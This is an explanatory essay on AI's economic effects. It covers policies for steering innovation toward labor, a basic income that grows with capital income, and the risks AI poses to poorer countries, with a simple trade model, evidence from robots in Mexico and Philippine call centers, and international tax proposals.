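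The Economic Innovation Group's best example is the mechanical telephone switch. When AT&T automated its exchanges, it eliminated one of the most common jobs for American women. Many operators were less likely to be working years later, and those who found new jobs tended to earn less. Younger women who entered the labor market afterwards did not suffer lasting harm, because other employers hired them, and the mechanical switches led to the digital ones behind modern telecommunications. The group concludes that governments should help the workers who lose their jobs and leave the technology alone. The example supports helping displaced workers, but how well it applies to AI depends on whether other industries will still be hiring, which is less certain when many industries adopt a technology at the same time.

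Korinek and Stiglitz conceded much of this in 2021. They wrote that their policies are harder to apply to more fundamental innovations. But they answered that people often have a sense of who will gain and lose, and that innovators may know even when officials do not. A government could also commit in advance to reward or penalize innovations only after their effects became clear. Inventors would then have a reason to use what they know about the likely effects, and officials would not need to forecast them.

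This is a good reply to the problem of forecasting, but measuring effects afterwards is hard too. The American and Danish data in the previous section still leave it unclear how much AI has affected jobs and pay. A government that had promised to penalize labor-saving AI would not know from this evidence whom to penalize. Korinek and Stiglitz themselves changed their minds about ride-hailing after the platforms had been operating for years. The promise also has to be believable, because by the time the effects are clear, the invention exists, and a penalty can discourage its use but no longer its development.

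In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu assumes that firms and scientists are best placed to experiment, but that the direction they take can be systematically wrong. His view differs from older industrial policy, which relied on governments to pick promising sectors. In a discussion at Harvard summarized by Tony Ditta, he gave two main reasons why innovation goes in the wrong direction: innovators build on whatever is already popular or cheap, and prices leave out harms such as climate change or the effect of social media on children. These failures would justify intervention even if everyone were equally rich. Korinek and Stiglitz's baseline model makes a narrower case for intervention, because the market outcome in it is wrong only by the planner's standard for how income should be distributed.

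Clean energy is the main precedent for this kind of policy. Acemoglu cites the 2022 US Inflation Reduction Act, which introduced large subsidies for green technology. *Transition to Green Technology along the Supply Chain* (Aghion, Barrage and colleagues, 2025) gives both sides some support. In its model, calibrated to hydrogen-powered trucks and aircraft, the economy can get stuck with far too much pollution even with a carbon tax, so correcting prices may not be enough. But putting too much money into the wrong part of the supply chain can prevent the transition. Steering for wages would be harder, because a regulator can measure an engine's emissions but cannot determine a technology's effect on wages by inspecting the machine.

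Even officials who knew the effects might not act on that knowledge. The Economic Innovation Group warns that a few AI companies have most of the expertise and could shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals, especially if the goal is as hard to define as "labor-friendly" technology. Two of the five principles that Acemoglu set out at Harvard address this risk. He wants policymakers to listen to labor leaders and consumer advocates as well as business leaders and scientists, and to support new firms, because tax breaks and some subsidies mostly benefit established ones. His other three principles are regulation, taxes on harmful technologies and subsidies for desirable ones, all of which give companies something to lobby for. A general cut in labor taxes is much less vulnerable to this kind of influence because it doesn't require officials to choose which technologies to favor.

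### An income that grows as wages shrink

In his INET article, Korinek proposes a "Seed Universal Income" for when steering no longer works. This basic income would rise automatically with non-labor income (profits, rents and other returns to ownership). While steering still works, it would allow time to build this system.

Suppose the payment is 5 percent of non-labor income, a rate chosen only for illustration. In an economy that produces $100,000 per person, with 40 percent going to owners, everyone receives $2,000 a year. If output doubles and the owners' share rises to 80 percent, the payment grows to $8,000. The payment is small while most people still live on wages, and it grows fastest when wages are falling as a share of output.

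Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, support linking the payment to capital in a survey of policies for an economy in which AI can do every essential task. A fixed basic income would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy. They expect computing hardware and robots to be the scarce input, so most income would go to their owners. Taxes on capital would keep working, but a tax on AI software services, such as a "token tax" on the text that models process, could reduce inequality only until software became abundant and its share of income shrank.

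Korinek also mentions public ownership stakes in AI companies. Growiec and colleagues prefer a related idea, universal basic capital, which gives every person a share of capital income that they cannot sell. The payments grow with the economy without any formula. A tax-funded income leaves ownership concentrated, and the owners would have reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. Owners might move their capital abroad under either scheme, and Growiec and colleagues think both would work better if countries coordinated.

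## How could AI make poorer countries worse off, and what could they do?

A basic income linked to profits helps people only if their own government can tax those profits. In their 2021 development paper, Korinek and Stiglitz consider countries that can't tax the gains from AI because the people who receive them live abroad. Voters in the countries that gain have little reason to send money to those that lose, and Korinek and colleagues describe such transfers as "voluntary and limited". An innovation can therefore leave a whole country poorer even if it makes the world richer overall.

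### When capital replaces labor

In the paper's model, a poorer country owns only labor. It sells labor-intensive goods to richer countries, which combine them with capital (including people's skills) to make consumer goods:

*Y* = *K*<sup>α</sup> · *L*<sup>1−α</sup>

*Y* is world output, *K* and *L* are the world's capital and labor, and α is capital's share of income. The country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, equal the wage, (1−α)*Y*/*L*.

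An innovation raises α, so capital does some of the work that labor used to do. This changes the wage in two ways:

Δ*w*/*w* ≈ ln(*K*/*L*) · Δα − Δα/(1−α)

The first term is the productivity effect, the rise in output that comes from replacing scarce labor with plentiful capital. The second is the displacement effect, the fall in labor's share of that output.

As an illustration, suppose the world has 2 units of capital per worker and capital's share rises from 1/3 to 0.4. Output goes up by 4.7 percent, but labor's share falls by a tenth, and wages drop by 5.7 percent. Output would have had to rise by 11 percent to keep wages steady. What this does to a country depends on how much capital its people own:

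| Capital per worker | Income per worker before | Income per worker after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.79 | −5.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.92 | −2.3% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.06 | +0.5% |
| 2 (world average) | 1.26 | 1.32 | +4.7% |
| 4 | 1.68 | 1.85 | +10.0% |

For a small change starting from 1/3, every country with less than about 0.87 units of capital per worker loses. If half the world's workers lived in a country with no capital and half in one with 4 units per worker, the rich country could fully compensate the poor one with less than a third of its gain. But the poor country's government couldn't raise this money by taxing winners at home, because everyone there has lost.

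Innovations of this kind do not always cut wages. Producers adopt one only if the world has more than 1 unit of capital per worker, and wages fall only if it has less than *e*<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>, or about 4.5 units when capital's share is 1/3. Above that, labor is so scarce that the productivity effect outweighs the fall in labor's share of income. These thresholds depend on the units in which the model measures capital, so they can't be compared with a real country's statistics. The formula is easier to apply to changes in income shares. If capital's share starts at 1/3, a technology that shifts 1 percent of total income from labor to capital lowers wages unless it raises output by at least 1.5 percent.

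### After investment catches up

So far the amount of capital in the example has been fixed. But the innovation raises the return on capital by about 26 percent, which gives people a reason to build more. In standard growth models, they keep building until the return is back at its long-run level, which depends on how patient people are and how fast consumption grows. By then the world has 46 percent more capital, and wages are about 10 percent higher than before the innovation. The country that owns only labor is better off, but it falls further behind because world output has grown by 22 percent, more than its wages.

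Wages recover because labor is the only input that people cannot produce more of. If production also needs land or natural resources, their owners take part of the gain from the extra capital. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that wages can then stay lower permanently.

Korinek and Stiglitz's formulas suggest that an innovation is unlikely to lower wages in the long run in the Cobb-Douglas version of the model, because it would have to add almost nothing to output. Suppose resources earn a tenth of income and capital a third. A technology that shifts 1 percent of income from labor to capital then lowers wages in the short run unless it raises output by at least 1.8 percent. To avoid lowering wages in the long run, it needs to raise output by only 0.18 percent before any new investment.

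The prospects are much worse if machines can do everything workers do. Employers will then pay a worker no more than it costs to have a machine do the same work, and in the long run the return on capital determines that cost. All further gains go to the owners of natural resources, so a country with good farmland might prosper while one with only labor would not.

### Oil exporters and "superstar countries"

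Korinek and Stiglitz apply the same model to countries that export natural resources. If AI helps producers use skilled labor in place of oil, for example, the price of oil falls and oil exporters can buy less food. That would be good for the climate but could be disastrous for an exporter with little else to sell. Exporters of rare earth metals might fare quite differently. Korinek and Stiglitz expected AI to reduce total demand for energy and resources, even though data centers use a lot of electricity, but this was a guess that does not follow from the model.

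A country can also fall behind because the profits from AI go to other countries. AI systems are expensive to develop and cost almost nothing to copy, and companies with more data can train better ones, so a few firms can serve the whole world. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that these firms' home countries will become "superstar countries" that collect most of the profits. They doubt that poorer countries could make up the loss by selling data. Poorer countries may find it harder to catch up, too, because companies keep much of their knowledge about AI to themselves, whereas earlier technologies relied more on publicly funded research that anyone could use.

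### Why East Asia's route may be closing

Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to concentrate on growing rice, which it was relatively good at. It chose industry instead. Like much of East Asia, it began by exporting simple goods made with cheap labor and moved on to more complex ones. Korinek and Stiglitz consider this the most successful development strategy so far, because factories provided jobs, skills, foreign currency and tax revenue.

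Korinek and Stiglitz think AI will close off development based on cheap labor, since that labor is worth less when machines can do the work. The jobs that firms can most easily send abroad may also be the easiest to automate, and firms that automate may bring production home. Korinek and Stiglitz also cite the economist Lant Pritchett's argument that immigration restrictions keep wages in rich countries much higher than the world's supply of labor would justify, which gives inventors there too strong an incentive to replace unskilled workers. Once a machine exists, it costs little to use it in poorer countries too.

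A crowded country that imports much of its food and pays for it with factory exports would fare worst. If a new technology makes those goods cheaply enough, wages there could fall below what workers need to feed themselves. China, by contrast, may be among the winners because it no longer depends on cheap labor. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that even a 10 percent chance of significant labor-saving innovation would justify preparing for it, though they do not claim to know how likely large losses are.

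### What robots have done to trade

The best evidence on automation abroad comes from industrial robots, and it is mixed. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, compared 1,805 local labor markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. Some had specialized early on in exporting goods that American factories later began to make with robots. American firms might have bought robots because of conditions in Mexico, so Faber used robot adoption in other countries to isolate the effect of the technology.

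An area of Mexico with average exposure to American robots ended up with an employment rate 0.43 percentage points lower than an area with none. That amounts to about 270,000 jobs nationwide, assuming cheaper goods did not create many jobs elsewhere in the country. The losses came after 2000 and fell mostly on machine operators with little schooling. The same areas had shown no unusual trend between 1970 and 1990, before robots were common.

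Faber also estimates that American robots cut the growth of Mexican exports by about 20 percent between 2004 and 2014. This result is less secure, because it is no longer statistically significant when the sample is limited to areas that already had export assembly plants in 1990. Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, studied the same decade and found a much smaller effect. They estimate that one more American robot per thousand workers, about twice the actual increase, lowers growth in exports to the United States per worker by 6.7 percent. They found no overall effect on wage employment.

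Across many rich countries, robots seem to have increased trade with poorer ones. *Robots, Tasks, and Trade* (Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers, 2020) finds that when an industry in a rich country has 10 percent more robots per worker, it imports 6.1 percent more from less developed countries and exports 11.8 percent more to them. Robots make some imports unnecessary, but they also lower costs, so the industry sells more and needs more parts from abroad. In simulations based on these estimates, poorer countries probably gain overall, partly because the goods they buy get cheaper.

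Both findings could be right. Faber points out that the increase in imports disappears when Bastos and colleagues look only at the United States, which buys most of Mexico's exports. When their customers adopt robots, countries that supply parts may gain, while those that assemble finished goods may lose. The losses Korinek and Stiglitz describe therefore do occur in particular places, but they are not what usually happened with robots.

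AI may replace workers more completely than robots did. At the IMF, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) simulate this in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, using a rich region that produces 15 times as much per person as a poor one. They double the productivity of "robots" (AI and automation in general). How much each region gains depends on how many robots it uses, which depends on wages. If wages are 10 times as high in the rich region, its firms use 10 times as many robots per worker when the elasticity of substitution between robots and labor is 1, but 1,000 times as many when it is 3.

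In the simplest version, with an elasticity of 3, the rich region's output eventually grows by 39 percent. The poor region gains much less, and its output falls at first because people there invest their savings in the rich region's robots. Restricting capital flows would prevent most of this fall, but people in the poor region would miss out on the income from those robots. In a version with two goods, the poor region's output can fall permanently because the price of its exports drops, which is the loss Korinek and Stiglitz warn about. With an elasticity of 1, the gap between the regions does not widen.

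The permanent loss also depends on which workers the machines replace. Alonso and colleagues assume that robots replace unskilled workers, and note that the price of the poor region's exports would rise if robots replaced skilled workers instead. Language models are better at office work than at sewing shirts, so they could help a country that exports clothing and hurt one that exports customer service.

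### Outsourced services in the Philippines

The Philippines is one of the countries most exposed to losing outsourced service jobs to AI. Its exports of digitally delivered services grew from $4.2 billion in 2005 to $29.4 billion in 2023, according to World Bank figures reported by Manila Bulletin (2025). The sector employs 1.82 million people. The 1.6 million who work in contact centers make up about 40 percent of the world's customer service outsourcing workforce. The Manila Times (2026) reports that IMF researchers found that outsourcing has the highest share of Philippine jobs at risk of displacement by AI, and that the most exposed workers are women in well-paid service jobs.

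Call center employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million, according to Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, in Fortune (2026). In a later Fortune article, he writes that the country's unemployment rate fell from 9 percent in 2021 to about 5 percent in July 2026, and takes this as a sign that AI is not displacing offshore workers. The employment figures are good evidence of that up to 2025, but the unemployment rate is a poor test. It was high in 2021 because of the pandemic, and outsourcing accounts for only 3.7 percent of Philippine jobs. If one in twenty of those jobs vanished, unemployment would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

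Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* reports that the Philippine outsourcing association lowered its employment forecast for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, compared with 1.90 million in 2025. The association expects revenue to grow by 5.3 percent in 2026 and employment by 3.6 percent, partly because companies are automating more of the work. Official job counts may miss some losses, because employers can suspend workers without pay for up to six months instead of dismissing them. Unions say that thousands have been suspended.

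So far, AI seems to have slowed hiring without reducing total employment. Slower hiring is still a serious problem for a development strategy that relies on these jobs multiplying, as factory jobs did in East Asia. It is also a problem for Korinek and Stiglitz's suggestion that call centers could be one replacement for manufacturing, though they warned that services that firms can outsource may also be easier to automate.

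### What poorer countries can do on their own

Poorer countries mostly adopt technologies that others have invented. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore want them to steer adoption by choosing technologies that raise demand for labor, adapting them to local conditions and favoring foreign investors who use them. Knowledge spills over to competitors when firms adopt a technology as well as when they invent one, so governments have a reason to intervene.

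Steering adoption is less promising in industries that compete with foreign factories. In the model, wages fall because the world price of labor-intensive goods falls, and a small country cannot change that price by using different machines at home. An exporter that chose a technology for its effect on jobs might lose its customers. Steering is more promising in health care, care for the elderly and schools, which do not face this competition. Korinek and Stiglitz see a role for AI in all three, but expect that governments will have to pay for much of it because private providers are often small.

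In agriculture, AI could use data on local soil and weather to advise farmers on what to plant and when. Farmers would need someone to adapt the advice to their area, so Korinek and Stiglitz recommend public advisory services like those that spread farming knowledge in the United States in the 19th century. Online markets could also get farmers better prices by weakening middlemen. But if AI makes farmers in every country more productive, crop prices may fall and offset part of the gain, as happened before the Great Depression in the 2017 paper's example.

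Public investment is their other main proposal. Building roads or internet networks creates jobs for unskilled workers and makes the economy more productive, and the benefits may be harder to steal than cash payments. But poorer countries struggle to raise the money because so many people work informally. Digital platforms could help a little by recording income that governments could not see before, such as taxi fares.

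More recent research emphasizes skills. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, model a world economy in which countries differ in their industries' exposure to AI, their preparation for it, and their access to data and technology. They find that AI widens income gaps between countries, and that the gaps would probably persist even if poorer countries improved their preparation and access. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, recommend investing in people's ability to learn and apply new technology, and designing AI so that it takes less skill to adopt. On this view, cheap access to a good model does not help much where few people can use it.

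### What needs agreement between countries

International rules could bring some of the profits from AI to the countries where its users live. Multinationals can shift profits to low-tax countries by setting the prices their subsidiaries charge each other. Korinek and Stiglitz would instead use a formula to divide each company's worldwide profit among countries.

The choice of formula can greatly change how much profit a poorer country can tax. Suppose a manufacturer with $10 billion in profit has 5 percent of its employees in the country but only 1 percent of its sales. A formula based on sales would let the country tax $100 million of the profit, while one that weighted sales and employees equally would let it tax $300 million. If the company were instead an AI company with many users in the country but no staff, the country would do better under the sales formula.

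Korinek and Stiglitz also wanted a global minimum tax on multinationals, to stop countries from undercutting each other's tax rates. They thought a minimum tax on capital might encourage inventors to develop technology that saves capital instead of labor. In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15 percent for companies with annual revenue above €750 million, and the European Union, Britain and Japan began to apply it in 2024. But in January 2026, the participating countries exempted American multinationals from the rules that let one country tax profits a company has booked in another.

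A poorer country can still charge American companies 15 percent on the profits they book there. That doesn't help much with digital companies, which can earn money from a country's users while booking little profit there. A separate agreement would have given the users' countries the right to tax part of those profits, but governments missed the June 2024 deadline for signing it.

The same conflict of interest arises in competition policy. The United States and China have little reason to break up AI companies when they share in the profits those companies make abroad, and most poorer countries are too small to take on such companies alone. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that these countries set up a joint competition authority, as European countries have done through the EU.

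Patents should be easier to reform. Inventors earn most of their money in rich countries, so letting poorer countries use an invention for free would hardly reduce the incentive to invent. But this would help less with AI than with medicines, because AI companies can keep their algorithms secret and may not need patents.

Rules on data are more urgent because governments are already writing them into trade agreements, which are hard to change later. Korinek and Stiglitz object that the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada gave technology companies more protection with little public debate. They want rules requiring large companies to share data, so that firms in poorer countries have a chance to compete. They hope rich countries will accept some of these reforms out of self-interest, since poorer countries may turn against open trade if they see it as a way to extract money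 from them.
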